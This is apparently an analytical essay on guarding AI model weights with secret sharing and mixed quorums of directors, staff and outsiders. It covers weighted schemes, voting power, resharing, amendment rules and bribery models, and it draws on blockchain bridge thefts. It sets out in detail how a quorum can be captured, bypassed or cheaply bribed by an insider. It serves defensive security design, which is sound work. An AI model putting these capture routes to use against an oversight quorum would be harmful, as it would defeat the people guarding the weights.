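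France avoids this by settling its position internally and casting one vote. A constituency does the equivalent when its members share one summand of the key. Hameed and Slinko use the term "composition" for replacing one keyholder with a group that has its own internal rule. They suggest a company might use it to replace a departing expert with several less experienced ones. They also prove that composing two weighted rules may produce a rule that is not weighted. "One from each constituency" is an example. It starts with three keyholders who must all agree and replaces each with a group in which any one member is enough.

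Composition can also reduce the number of shares when weights would work. Implementing the Security Council's rule by giving members multiple shares takes 45 shares. A dealer could instead use 15, one per member, by splitting the key into six summands, giving one to each permanent member, and sharing the sixth among the other ten members so that any four can recover it.

An AI company could use weights to give an outside safety institute a veto over the roster of nine. If the institute has a weight of 5, each of the nine people has a weight of 1 and the quota is 10, the nine cannot reach the quota without the institute, and the institute needs any five of them. However, if the institute closes or loses its shares, nobody can open the model.

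### Why weight is not power

A keyholder's weight can be a poor guide to their influence. Suppose three keyholders have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and the quota is 51. The keyholder with 50 can open the model with either of the others, but the other two cannot open it together because their weights total only 50. The keyholder with a weight of 1 therefore has as much influence as the one with 49.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each keyholder's voting power. A member of an authorised set has a decisive vote if its departure would leave the set short of the quota. A keyholder's index is its share of all the decisive votes, counted across every authorised set. Here the authorised sets are {50, 49}, {50, 1} and all three keyholders together. Both members of each pair are decisive, but only the largest keyholder is decisive in the set of three. The largest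 keyholder therefore has three of the five decisive votes and the others have one each, so the indices are 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

A small change in the quota can remove a keyholder's influence completely. If the quota is 52, the pair with weights of 50 and 1 no longer meets it. The smallest keyholder is then never decisive, and Hameed and Slinko call such a keyholder a dummy. A company could announce that an outside body holds a share of the key even though that share never affects the outcome.

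Giving a chief executive a heavier share produces similar surprises. In the table, the chief executive has a weight of 3 and the other eight people on the roster have a weight of 1 each, so the chief executive has 27 per cent of the total weight of 11.

| Quota | Chief executive's Banzhaf index | Fewest people needed, including the chief executive | Fewest people needed without the chief executive |
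|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 35% | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 18% | 7 | Impossible |

At a quota of 3, the chief executive can open the model alone. At a quota of 9, the chief executive needs six other people to open it but can stop everyone else from doing so. The index is 18 per cent in both cases because it does not distinguish the power to open from the power to block. That distinction matters most to an AI developer worried about its own leadership. Such a developer should examine the authorised and blocking sets directly and treat the index as a warning that weights can mislead.

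The index also counts every combination of keyholders equally, as though each person decided by tossing a coin, but directors of the same company are likely to agree more often than that. The three directors have a combined weight of 5, so at a quota of 6 they need one more person, who can be an employee. Under "any 5 of 9", which is also a simple majority, they would need two more. The chief executive's extra weight therefore makes it easier for the leadership to gain control of the model.

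Giving outsiders more weight creates the opposite problem, because the extra weight that lets them block access also brings them close to gaining it. Suppose each of the three outsiders has a weight of 2, each of the company's six directors and employees has a weight of 1, and the quota is 7. The company's people have a total weight of 6, so they always need an outsider. But the outsiders also have a total weight of 6, so they can open the model with the help of one employee. If the company only wants the outsiders to be able to refuse, it can require one outsider's share without giving outsiders extra weight.

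### What heavier shares cost

A small roster needs little storage. The safety institute with a weight of 5 would hold five numbers of 32 bytes each, or 160 bytes. Storage becomes a serious problem on blockchains, where a participant's weight often reflects how much currency it has committed to the network. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) uses data from the Aptos blockchain, where 104 participants had a total weight of about 847 million. At 32 bytes per unit of weight, their shares would take up 27 gigabytes. Much of the recent research on weighted secret sharing is about avoiding storage requirements like this.

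One way to shorten the shares is to leave a gap between two thresholds, as *Cryptography with Weights* (Garg, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does. Any group whose total weight reaches the reconstruction threshold can recover the key, and any group at or below a lower privacy threshold learns nothing about it. Between the two, the scheme guarantees neither access nor secrecy. The dealer hides the key inside a very large number and gives each keyholder the remainder after dividing that number by the keyholder's own prime. A group that knows the remainders after division by 7 and by 31 can identify any number below 7 × 31 = 217, and larger primes allow it to identify larger numbers. A keyholder with more weight therefore gets a larger prime instead of more shares. Each unit of weight adds about one bit to the share, compared with 256 bits when every unit is a separate share of a 256-bit key.

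The method saves space only when the weights are large. According to *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025), the gap must be more than about twice the key's length, or 512 units of weight for a 256-bit key. A company whose weights are 1s and 3s would have to multiply them all by more than 512 to get that gap between consecutive whole numbers. Each ordinary keyholder would then hold over 512 bits instead of 256, so for nine people the newer scheme would make the shares longer.

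*Weighted Secret Sharing from Wiretap Channels* (Benhamouda, Halevi and Stambler, 2023) also uses a gap, but hides the key with noise. The dealer gives each keyholder random noise, with more for those with larger weights, and publishes an encoded copy of the key with everyone's noise added. A group can subtract its own noise, and an error-correcting code recovers the key if little enough noise remains. In one version, the length of a share does not depend on the number of keyholders or the size of their weights, although it grows as the gap narrows.

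They also point out that rounding the weights achieves much of the saving, an idea Tonkikh and Freitas develop further. Their program, Swiper, replaces large weights with a few whole-number "tickets", each of which entitles its holder to one ordinary share. It can guarantee, for example, that any group with less than a third of the weight gets less than half of the tickets. This took 27 tickets for the 104 participants in Aptos and 293 for Algorand, a blockchain with 42,920 participants in their data. A narrower gap between the two fractions requires more tickets. When groups with less than a third of the weight had to get less than three eighths of the tickets, Algorand needed 13,475.

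These totals also leave most participants without a ticket. This may be acceptable on a blockchain where many people hold tiny amounts, but on a roster of ten, an outsider whose weight rounds down to zero is no longer a keyholder. Tonkikh and Freitas acknowledge that rounding changes participants' relative weights and so may not preserve fairness. They suggest restoring the exact quota with a preliminary vote in which everyone uses their original weight, and honest participants release their shares only if the vote passes. A colluding group with enough tickets could ignore the vote, so this protects a key only if dishonest participants hold no more weight than originally assumed.

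Rounding does not suit every rule, because some weighted rules can be expressed exactly only with enormous weights. *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes*, by Farràs and Guiot, cites a general upper limit on the total weight that grows faster than exponentially with the number of keyholders. Its scheme keeps the shares short by moving most of the information into a public file, whose size grows faster than the square of the number of keyholders. *Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity* (Goel, Sasmal and Wang, 2026) presents a scheme whose resource needs do not depend on the weights. It also handles any rule that a reasonably small network of ANDs and ORs can express, which includes constituency rules. However, it needs a trusted setup, meaning that someone must generate the system's starting values honestly.

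These savings don't matter to an AI company with ten keyholders, but a dishonest dealer would. A dealer who answers to the chief executive could give the safety institute five worthless numbers, and nobody might notice until the company needed the key. For schemes based on remainders, Shehata and colleagues have the dealer publish a proof that all the shares are consistent, without revealing any of them. They estimate that the proof would take up less than two kilobytes even for Ethereum's hundreds of large participants, but their unoptimised test program took more than five minutes to produce one for only four parties. They conclude that this is currently too slow for practical use.

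A group with a small roster can use an older check that works with ordinary shares, introduced by the cryptographer Paul Feldman in 1987. Shehata and colleagues use it as their baseline. The dealer publishes one value for each share and one for each unit of the quota. The safety institute's rule has 14 shares and a quota of 10, so the dealer would publish 24 values, or 768 bytes at the sizes Shehata and colleagues assume.

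### Where weights are useful

Tonkikh and Freitas give two reasons for blockchains to use weighted shares, which mostly don't apply to an AI company. First, anyone can join an open network under many names, so counting participants would reward whoever invented the most identities. A company that chooses its keyholders knows who they are. Second, people with more invested in a system are supposed to be more committed to keeping it stable. In an AI company, those people may be the chief executive and the largest investors, whom the quorum may need to restrain. Unequal weights are easier to justify between bodies of very different size, such as states with votes over AI chips.

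Weights can also reflect reliability. Tonkikh and Freitas describe an early proposal for distributed storage that gave each computer a weight based on its estimated chance of failure. A company could give more weight to an institution with guarded premises and trained staff than to an individual who keeps a share at home. This would help protect against theft and loss, but a well-guarded institution may not be independent of the company.

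The strongest argument for weights is that they can reduce the number of people the company has to gather. Suppose each constituency on the roster of nine appoints a lead with a weight of 5 and two deputies with a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 15. The three leads can open the model together. If one lead is away, the other two need five of the six deputies, including at least one from the absent lead's constituency. If a whole constituency refuses, the other two have a combined weight of only 14. Every constituency therefore has to take part, as under "any 7 of 9", but three people can be enough. However, if any two leads are absent, the remaining members cannot open the model. A constituency rule also needs only three people, and it lets any member of a constituency stand in for its lead.

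The company can require approval from each constituency and also give weights to the members within one. Benaloh and Leichter show how to share a key under any combination of ANDs, ORs and thresholds, by dividing it at each step and passing the pieces down. Suppose the outsiders are an audit firm with a weight of 2 and two academics with a weight of 1 each, and the rule requires one director, one employee and outsiders with a total weight of 2. Either the firm alone or both academics together can then give the outsiders' approval, so losing the firm's shares would not lock the company out. The dealer needs to issue only ten numbers, two of them to the firm.

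A rule can also combine a minimum total weight with the group requirement. If the company requires one person from each constituency and a total weight of 6, the chief executive's weight of 3 can reduce the number of other people needed, but the directors still cannot act without the employee and the outsider.

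## Who belongs to a constituency, and who can change the rule

The arithmetic behind a constituency rule depends only on the numbers people enter. In the earlier example with a key of 11, anyone who enters a 5 meets the requirement for a director, whether or not they sit on the board. The rule therefore protects the weights only if the right people hold the right shares, which can change as people join, leave or switch jobs. It also matters who can reissue shares or rewrite the rule, because someone with that power may be able to get the weights without the quorum.

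### Four hard cases

Suppose the roster of nine requires one person from each constituency, and an employee with a share joins the board in place of a departing director. If she holds both a staff share and a director's share, she and one outsider can open the weights, although the company wanted to require three people. If the rule also requires at least five shares in total, she counts twice, so four people are enough. Secret sharing cannot ensure that the shares come from different people, but an approval service can, by counting each person once. It would not help if she handed back the staff share, because the share is a number she already knows. The other keyholders have to change their shares so that hers no longer works with them.

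A rule that outsiders must not be company employees would still admit a consultant who gets most of her income from the company, while a ban on all payment would rule out a fee for holding the share. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1* allows some payment. The foundation behind the rollup covers council members' expenses and may pay them a stipend, but members should not have conflicts of interest that would regularly affect their impartiality. An AI company could set a more exact rule by paying each keyholder a fixed fee, whatever they decide, and excluding anyone with other income from the company.

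Any test based on job title would still count a director nominated by the chief executive as a director. This makes little difference if the rule requires one director, because the chief executive may already hold a director's share. If it requires two, the chief executive and the nominee can meet the requirement together. A test based on who can appoint and dismiss a keyholder would count them as one. It would do the same with an outsider chosen by the chief executive, a more serious case because the outsiders' share is the one the leadership lacks. But if applied consistently, the test would also count many employees as one with the chief executive.

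Two outsiders may also have the same employer. Optimism's charter allows at most one council member from any entity, including its employees and affiliates, and Optimism repeated this condition in its 2025 elections for six seats. The winners included OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, and L2BEAT, which assesses such councils, so the condition does not keep interested organisations out. A check at election time also misses a member who later takes a job with another member's employer.

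### Counting entities instead of keys

L2BEAT counts all the keys an entity holds as one, a practice its specification has set out since March 2025. L2BEAT also changes the threshold to the smallest number of entities that together hold enough keys to act. The table applies this method to the roster of nine, first treating two outsiders with the same employer as one entity, then treating all the directors and staff as one.

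| Rule as written | Two outsiders count as one | Directors and staff count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Any 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Any 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

Counting two outsiders as one entity turns "any 7 of 9" into 6 of 8, which is exactly L2BEAT's minimum for a council. Counting the directors and staff as one entity turns the same rule into 2 of 4, because the company's six keys and any one outsider's key are enough. The figures differ only because of what the assessor treats as an entity. The second figure is more informative for a company worried about its own leadership.

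L2BEAT's figure covers only how many entities can act, so a company should also count how many can block. Suppose a constituency rule requires approval from two of the three outsiders, and two of them work for the same university. The university can supply both approvals, or it can block access by withholding both, because the third outsider's approval is not enough. One employer can then exercise a veto that the company meant to require two independent people.

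Counting entities also doesn't change the rule itself, since the software or the arithmetic still accepts each key separately. To fix this, the company has to give the university a single seat. In a guide for the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin, Michael Lewellen and a co-author describe how to do this with a "Safe-of-Safes", in which each member organisation has one vote and runs its own multisig to decide how to use it. The organisation can then replace its own people without involving the rest of the council. With secret sharing, the university's people would divide one share among themselves.

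### Issuing new shares when someone leaves

The obvious way to replace a keyholder, rebuilding the key on one machine and sharing it again, gives the key to any attacker who controls that machine. Wong, Wang and Wing reject it for this reason in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*. Passing an old share to a successor instead lets an attacker combine shares taken from the old and new committees. In an example from Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019), recovering a key takes three shares. An attacker who corrupts two members of the old committee and two of the new one gets three different shares without ever controlling three members of either committee. CHURP, the system the post describes, deals with this by raising the number of shares needed during the handover.

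Desmedt and Jajodia (1997) showed in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* how any authorised set can issue new shares without rebuilding the key. The earlier constituency example shows how this works. The outsiders' summand is 14, and any two outsiders can recover it. Outsiders 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 0, 3 and 6, and all sums are modulo 17. Outsider 3 leaves and outsider 4 takes the seat.

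Outsiders 1 and 2 each treat their share as a secret and split it with a fresh random line. If the random slopes are 5 and 2, outsider 1 uses the line 0 + 5x and outsider 2 uses 3 + 2x. Each sends the new group the values of their line at 1, 2 and 4. Every recipient then doubles the piece from outsider 1 and subtracts the piece from outsider 2, the same formula that would have recovered the summand from the old shares.

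| Recipient | Piece from outsider 1 | Piece from outsider 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Outsider 2 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Outsider 4 | 3 | 11 | 12 |

The new shares lie on the line 14 + 8x, so any two of them still give 14, although nobody calculated 14 while creating them. The departed outsider's old share is not on that line, so combining it with outsider 1's new share gives 13 instead of 14, and therefore the wrong key.

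The directors and staff need a different procedure. Each of them holds a whole summand, so resharing it would give everyone the same number back. To remove an employee, the remaining staff can add a random number to their summand while the directors subtract it from theirs. If the number is 4, the staff's 9 becomes 13 and the directors' 5 becomes 1. The total is still 28, or 11 modulo 17, but the former employee's 9 doesn't work with the new shares.

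Both procedures depend on people erasing their old numbers. If outsider 1 secretly keeps the old 0, combining it with the departed outsider's 6 gives 14. According to Desmedt and Jajodia, the old shares become useless if the members of a blocking set erase theirs, which here means two of the three original outsiders. But nobody can prove that they have deleted a number, and a company cannot expect much help from a keyholder who left on bad terms.

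A dishonest keyholder could also sabotage the change. Wong and colleagues noticed that in Desmedt and Jajodia's procedure, an old keyholder can split a random number instead of a real share, leaving the new group with shares that rebuild the wrong key. They add a check against a fingerprint of the original key; the fingerprint does not reveal the key. If the check fails, the new keyholders know someone cheated but may not know who, so they have to try again with a different authorised set. Under "any 5 of 9" with four dishonest keyholders, this could take up to 125 restarts. In *PIVOT*, Sharma and Srivastava (2026) have keyholders sign their contributions and attach proofs, so that anyone can identify who sent a faulty contribution. They also have keyholders erase their old shares only after accepting the new ones, because a change that fails halfway could otherwise destroy the key.

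### Why old shares still open old copies

Resharing replaces the shares but keeps the same key. Sharma and Srivastava present this as an advantage, because a database encrypted with the key stays usable when its guardians change. For model weights it is also a risk, because a complete set of old shares can still rebuild the key, although old shares do not combine with new ones. If a former director, a former employee and two former outsiders all kept their shares from the same period, they could decrypt any copy of the weights that the key protects.

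To prevent this, the company has to encrypt the weights again with a new key and split that key among the current keyholders. It also has to destroy every copy encrypted with the old key, including backups. Re-encrypting the weights requires the normal quorum, because they must be decrypted first. It does not protect a copy that a thief has already taken. That copy stays unreadable only as long as the old keyholders do not combine their shares, so the company continues to depend on people who may have left years ago.

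An approval service avoids most of this problem because removing someone from its list ends their power to approve, but old approvals can still be a risk. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, a specification for multisigs with a waiting period, explains that removing the waiting period can make delayed or cancelled transactions executable again if they still have valid signatures. A service that guards weights should therefore give each approval an expiry date and cancel all outstanding approvals when the membership changes.

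### Changing the rule itself

Anyone who can issue shares or assign roles can bypass a constituency rule. An administrator who can relabel accounts in an approval service could mark three friends as a director, an employee and an outsider, and the service would accept their approvals. The weights are therefore only as safe as the easiest route to them, whether by opening the file or by changing the conditions for opening it. Add-on programs can provide another route. In Optimism's design, an add-on that members have enabled can act without their signatures and without the waiting period.

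With secret sharing alone, a company cannot make changing the rule harder than opening the weights, because any group authorised to open them can use Desmedt and Jajodia's procedure to issue shares to new people under a new rule. Loosening a rule is easier than tightening it. Under "any 3 of 9", three keyholders can issue new shares that let any two holders open the weights. They can also issue shares under a rule that requires five, but any three of the old shares will still open the weights until seven of the nine keyholders have erased theirs.

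An approval service can set a separate quorum for amendments. Suppose access to the weights requires approval from one person in each of three constituencies. If the same quorum can amend the rule, the leadership needs to persuade only one outsider, once, to remove the outsiders from all later decisions. If those three people can already export a complete copy of the current model, the amendment gives them little more access to it, but it also affects every model the company trains afterwards.

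If an amendment required two people from each constituency, the leadership would have to persuade two outsiders. But if two of the three outsiders die or lose their keys, the company can no longer amend the rule, even to replace them. It can still access the weights with the third outsider's approval, but loses access if that person becomes unavailable too. A stricter quorum therefore works better for changing the requirements than for replacing members.

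The third option is to let each constituency fill its own seats, so that directors cannot choose the outsiders who are supposed to check them. The resharing example works this way, since the outsiders replaced a member without involving anyone else. However, the same procedure would let two outsiders lower their own requirement from two people to one. The staff have even less protection, because each employee knows the whole staff summand and can give it to a director. Self-management also needs safeguards on an approval service. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Security Council Rotation Update* (2025), a security review for the rollup Arbitrum, explains that a malicious member who can change their own key might do so to escape removal. The software has to track a member's previous key so that an order to remove the old key also removes the new one.

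A company could combine these options by letting constituencies fill their seats while requiring a broad quorum to change the minimums. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar separation in his talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) for AI chips that enforce rules about which computations they may run. He argued that such chips need "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start the system and later share control with others without replacing the hardware. He also wanted updates to be able to rule out some future policies permanently. A service guarding model weights could use such an update to block any amendment that would reduce the outsiders' minimum to zero. The company would then have to keep finding outsiders for as long as it used the service.

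Optimism gives some of these powers to people outside the council. Its token holders elect the members, and in *Protocol Upgrade #8* the Optimism Foundation asked token holders to approve raising the council's threshold from 4 to 10 of 13. But the council carries out changes to its own membership. In August 2025, according to Optimism's *Security Council Communication Thread* (2025), it was about to sign transactions to remove two members and add two others. At a threshold of 10 of 13, any four members could block their own replacement by refusing to sign. Upgrades need approval from both the council and the Foundation, and the Foundation must also confirm the winners of council elections, so it can reject people elected to the council.

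Optimism also designed a way to remove inactive members without a vote. Under Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions*, anyone could trigger the removal of a member who had neither signed a transaction nor checked in within a set period. The software then reset the threshold to the lowest number that was at least 75 per cent of the remaining members, so a council of 13 would need 10 signatures and a council of 12 would need 9. Below a minimum size, control passed to a body named in advance. The mechanism was meant for lost keys, not for members acting in bad faith, and a quorum of members could remove the mechanism itself. The developers replaced it with a test of whether the whole group can still act. According to Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026), regular check-ins were inconvenient, especially for members who served mainly as backups, and a malicious member could pass every check while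 refusing to sign anything useful.

The percentage formula would defeat the purpose of a mixed quorum if applied to the roster of nine. If one outsider misses the deadline and the software removes them, "any 7 of 9" becomes "any 6 of 8", and the six directors and staff can open the weights without approval from either remaining outsider. A company that automatically removes inactive keyholders therefore needs to set a separate minimum for outsiders, or keep the threshold at seven until a new outsider fills the empty seat.

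## How far mixed quorums resist collusion

Even if the right people hold the right shares and nobody can quietly change the rule, a leader who wants the weights can still try to win over enough keyholders. A mixed quorum is supposed to make this harder. The argument for it assumes that such a leader has more hold over some groups than over others. It also assumes that keyholders in the same group tend to fail together, whether they give in to pressure, fall for a trick or lose their shares to a thief, while keyholders in different groups fail more independently. If all of this is true, then once one director has given way, requiring a second and third adds little protection, but requiring an outsider adds a great deal.

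### Buying a quorum from the roster of nine

To see how much it matters that a usurper has more influence over some approvers than others, suppose that winning over a director takes 1 unit of inducement, an employee 2 and an outsider 10. The inducements need not be money. A chief executive can offer directors and staff promotions, bonuses or continued employment, which mean little to someone who works elsewhere. The table gives the fewest units needed to capture the roster of nine under each rule, then the number needed if each outsider takes only 1.

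| Rule | Cheapest group to buy when outsiders cost 10 | Cost | Cost when outsiders cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 3 directors | 3 | 3 |
| Any 5 of 9 | 3 directors, 2 staff | 7 | 5 |
| One from each constituency | 1 director, 1 employee, 1 outsider | 13 | 4 |
| 5 of 9, with at least one from each | 3 directors, 1 employee, 1 outsider | 15 | 6 |
| Any 7 of 9 | 3 directors, 3 staff, 1 outsider | 19 | 8 |

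When outsiders are expensive, "one from each" costs almost twice as much to capture as "any 5 of 9", although it needs two fewer people. When outsiders are as cheap as directors, it costs less than "any 5 of 9", and its lead over "any 3 of 9" shrinks from 10 units to 1, which remains because the employee still costs 2. "One from each" and "any 5 of 9" cost the same to capture when an outsider costs 4. Below that price, requiring any five people protects a company better than requiring one person from each of the three groups.

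A usurper who needs one outsider's approval can corrupt whichever outsider is cheapest. If the three outsiders would cost 2, 10 and 50 to corrupt, a rule requiring one approval from each constituency costs only 5 in total to defeat. Extra outsiders on the roster protect against absence, but each one gives the usurper another person to try. This added risk is smaller if the outsiders tend to give in or refuse together, because a usurper refused by one will then probably be refused by the others too.

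A chief executive with a firm grip on the company may get the approval of its directors and staff without effort. The executive could then satisfy "any 3 of 9" or "any 5 of 9" without winning over anyone else, while each of the other three rules would require winning over exactly one outsider, for a total of 10. In this case, adding a minimum total of five to "one from each" gives no more protection than "one from each" alone, and neither does a threshold of seven. Requiring a second outsider would add another 10.

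One objection is that outsiders may be the weakest group. A university researcher who keeps a share at home has no security staff, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit her more easily than a company director. But this is also a reason to mix constituencies. If an outsider costs 1 to recruit and a director costs 10, every total in the table's third column stays the same, because the three groups are the same size and every rule treats them alike. A company that requires someone from every constituency does not have to guess who the usurper will be. The mixed rule fails only against someone who has leverage over all the groups.

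### Keys that share a controller

Most of the evidence on whether keyholders fail together comes from thefts from blockchain networks. These thefts are a poor sample, because a quorum that stopped a thief seldom makes the news, and most of the culprits were hackers rather than leaders. They do show how much the number of keys can differ from the number of people a thief has to defeat.

Ronin, a blockchain run by the games company Sky Mavis, had a bridge that held users' deposits while they moved money to and from Ethereum. Releasing the money required any five of nine keys, and Sky Mavis held four of the nine. On 23 March 2022 thieves used those four keys and a fifth, held by a separate organisation, Axie DAO. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that in November 2021 Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign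 certain transactions on its behalf, to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so control of Sky Mavis's systems was enough to meet the quorum.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators, the computers that held the keys. It raised the threshold from five to eight and, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different people control them. A simple constituency rule requiring one signature from outside Sky Mavis would not have stopped the theft, because Axie DAO's signature would have met the requirement. Requiring two outside signatures would have stopped the thieves with the five keys they had.

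An outsider would make the equivalent mistake with model weights if she let the company's staff approve routine requests in her name. Each step would seem harmless, and the roster would still list her as independent. Ronin had also set its threshold at only five because some validators were slow to keep up with the network. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

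Multichain, another bridge, had even less separation. Its signing key was split among several servers, which could sign together without reassembling it. After Chinese police took away its chief executive on 21 May 2023, the rest of the team contacted the servers' operators and learned that their access had been revoked. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) reports that the team then said all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, which nobody else could log in to. Splitting the key protected it against someone who broke into one server, but not against whoever controlled the account.

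More than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July. Fantom, a foundation that had deposited money there, sued, arguing that Multichain's terms had promised servers "incapable of one-person control" and that the loss was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control. The Singapore High Court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judge mostly relied on Fantom's version of the facts without testing it. But the statement about the cloud account came from Multichain's own team.

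Both cases support the premise that keyholders in one group fail together. Sky Mavis's four keys were compromised together because one company ran them, and Multichain's servers had a single owner. An AI company could easily repeat the mistake by giving shares to outsiders and then offering to store those shares on its own cloud account. Checking whether a roster is really mixed means finding out who administers the device that holds each share, who can reset its password and who else can approve in the keyholder's name.

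### Separate signers, shared tools

Keyholders can also fail together without a common boss. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.5 billion during a routine transfer because an attacker had masked what its signers saw (Bybit, 2025). Three of six signers approved the transaction. They were presumably all Bybit employees (Curvegrid, *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack*, 2025), and they worked through a platform supplied by a single outside company, Safe{Wallet} (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*). Bybit's chief executive said that every signer saw the correct address on the screen (quoted in Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*). Nobody bribed the signers, and there is no sign that any of them was disloyal; they believed the transfer was genuine.

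If Bybit had required an outsider's approval, an outsider using the same platform would probably have approved the transaction too. A higher threshold would have had the same weakness. An outsider would have helped if she had checked the transaction with another supplier's software or called someone to ask what the transfer was for. Keyholders for model weights also need a second, separate way to learn what a request will do, because a keyholder might think she is approving a backup when the request actually exports a complete copy to a new location.

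Chainflip, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, shows the same problem in a much larger group. It required 100 of its 150 validators to sign, and each held only part of the key, as White explains in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million using valid signatures that the network had never requested. The thief appears to have extracted enough parts of the key through one flaw in a software component the validators shared, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), though the investigation is still under way. Chainflip replaces its key every three days, but the theft began less than 20 hours after the attacker opened an account. One flaw seems to have been enough to defeat a threshold of 100, which is far higher than any an AI company could set with nine people.

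Personal ties can also connect members of different constituencies. In April 2026 thieves took $280 million from the trading platform Drift after gaining what the company called its "Security Council administrative powers", according to Garcia (2026), *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*. People posing as a trading firm had been building relationships with Drift's staff since autumn 2025 and had met them at industry conferences, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. The outsiders most qualified to guard AI weights are likely to attend the same conferences as the company's own researchers, so a patient impostor could befriend both groups.

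The premise that different groups fail independently is therefore the weakest of the three. Keyholders with different employers are less likely to all give in to the same boss, but having different employers does little to protect them against a shared supplier, a false display or a common acquaintance. A company can make the groups more independent by having each constituency choose its own devices and software, though this costs money and makes keyholders harder to support.

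### Bribes that cost almost nothing

The price table assumes that capturing a committee costs as much as buying the members whose approval is needed. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that it can cost almost nothing. In its example, a property developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbours on terms they all dislike. The sale needs two votes. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for his loss if his vote is decisive.

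Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two agree, his vote changes nothing, and voting yes earns him the penny. If they split, his yes decides the matter, but the developer makes up his loss and he still gains the penny. So all three vote yes. Since the sale would have passed without any one of them, nobody's vote was decisive, and the developer pays three pennies in total. Talking beforehand does not help the neighbours, because each still does better by voting yes whatever the others have promised.

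This method works for a committee of any size and any majority short of unanimity. It also works against a constituency rule if the usurper can assemble a group that could lose any one member and still open the weights. Under "one from each", two directors, two employees and two outsiders form such a group. Because none of the six is decisive, the cost falls from 13 units to six pennies, however much the outsiders dislike the plan. The method fails against a keyholder who has no substitute. If the rule required all three outsiders, each would be decisive and would need full compensation.

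Dal Bó's result requires that the briber can base payments on what everyone did. A usurper who collects shares can do this fairly easily, since she can see who has supplied one. She could even check that a purchased share is genuine by using the values that a dealer publishes to expose false shares. According to the abstract of the published article, Dal Bó (2007), a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently. If the developer can pay only for individual votes, or only for the result, she must compensate two of the three neighbours in full.

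A promised bribe also works only if the keyholders believe the briber will pay. Dal Bó notes that a briber who deals with one committee after another, such as a large corporation lobbying a legislature, has to protect its reputation for keeping promises. Someone who plans to seize a frontier model once has much less reason to pay afterwards, and the keyholders know it.

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) rules out payments that depend on other people's votes and still finds that capture is cheaper than it looks. In its example, a proposal needs two votes from three members. Each member privately draws a loss between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, that they will suffer if the proposal passes. A briber who approaches only two members has to offer each of them 1 to be certain of success, for a total of 2, but she can spend less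 by approaching all three.

To see why, suppose each member accepts the bribe if their loss is below some cutoff v. A member is decisive when exactly one of the other two accepts, which happens with probability 2v(1 − v). Someone whose loss is exactly v therefore expects to lose

v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

by accepting. This is never more than 8/27, the value it reaches at v = 2/3. If the bribe is slightly higher, no cutoff below 1 can hold, and everyone accepts. Three bribes cost about 8/9 in total, less than half the price of two. More generally, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest capture involves at least about 50 per cent more bribes than the number of votes required, or bribes for everyone if the committee is too small for that.

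The same calculation applies to a chief executive who already has the support of the directors and staff and needs only the outsiders. If the rule requires one of the three outsiders, a member is decisive when the other two refuse, so each bribe must exceed the maximum of v(1 − v)², which is 4/27. Capturing the outsiders then costs about 0.44 in total, compared with 1 for buying a single outsider outright. The total is about 0.89 if the rule requires two outsiders and 3 if it requires all three. The cost rises sharply only when all three are required, because none of them can be replaced, but one missing outsider then locks everyone out.

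### What changes in a small, known group

In both models, members of the committee care about the result and not about their own part in it. That seems wrong for keyholders. Someone who hands over a share may lose their job or face prosecution whether or not the plot succeeds, and many people would find it shameful. Dal Bó also analyses this case. If the result costs each of the three neighbours L and the act of voting yes costs each of them c, the cheapest capture costs

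min{3c, 2(L + c)}

The developer either pays all three for their complicity, so that no single vote is decisive, or fully compensates two. For "one from each" on the roster of nine, the same reasoning gives a cost per constituency of 2c or L + c, whichever is smaller. If L is 10, capturing all three constituencies costs 6 when c is 1 and 48 when c is 8.

A company can raise c more easily than L. It can record who approved each request, make keyholders personally liable under their contracts, and choose outside bodies whose reputation would suffer if they gave in. Dal Bó finds that secret voting protects a committee best when members care mainly about the result, while public voting is better when they mainly answer for their own votes. Keyholders seem closer to the second case, so their approvals should probably be visible at least to one another and to an auditor.

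As a further defence, Dal Bó considers letting members decide by secret vote whether to require unanimity, before they vote on the briber's proposal. This stops the briber from capturing the vote for free. If changing the rule takes a unanimous vote, however, the briber can still succeed by compensating one member in full. The model rules out every capture that harms the members more than it benefits the briber only if any single member can impose unanimity. An approval service could let any keyholder require all nine to approve a suspicious request, but each keyholder could then also obstruct legitimate requests.

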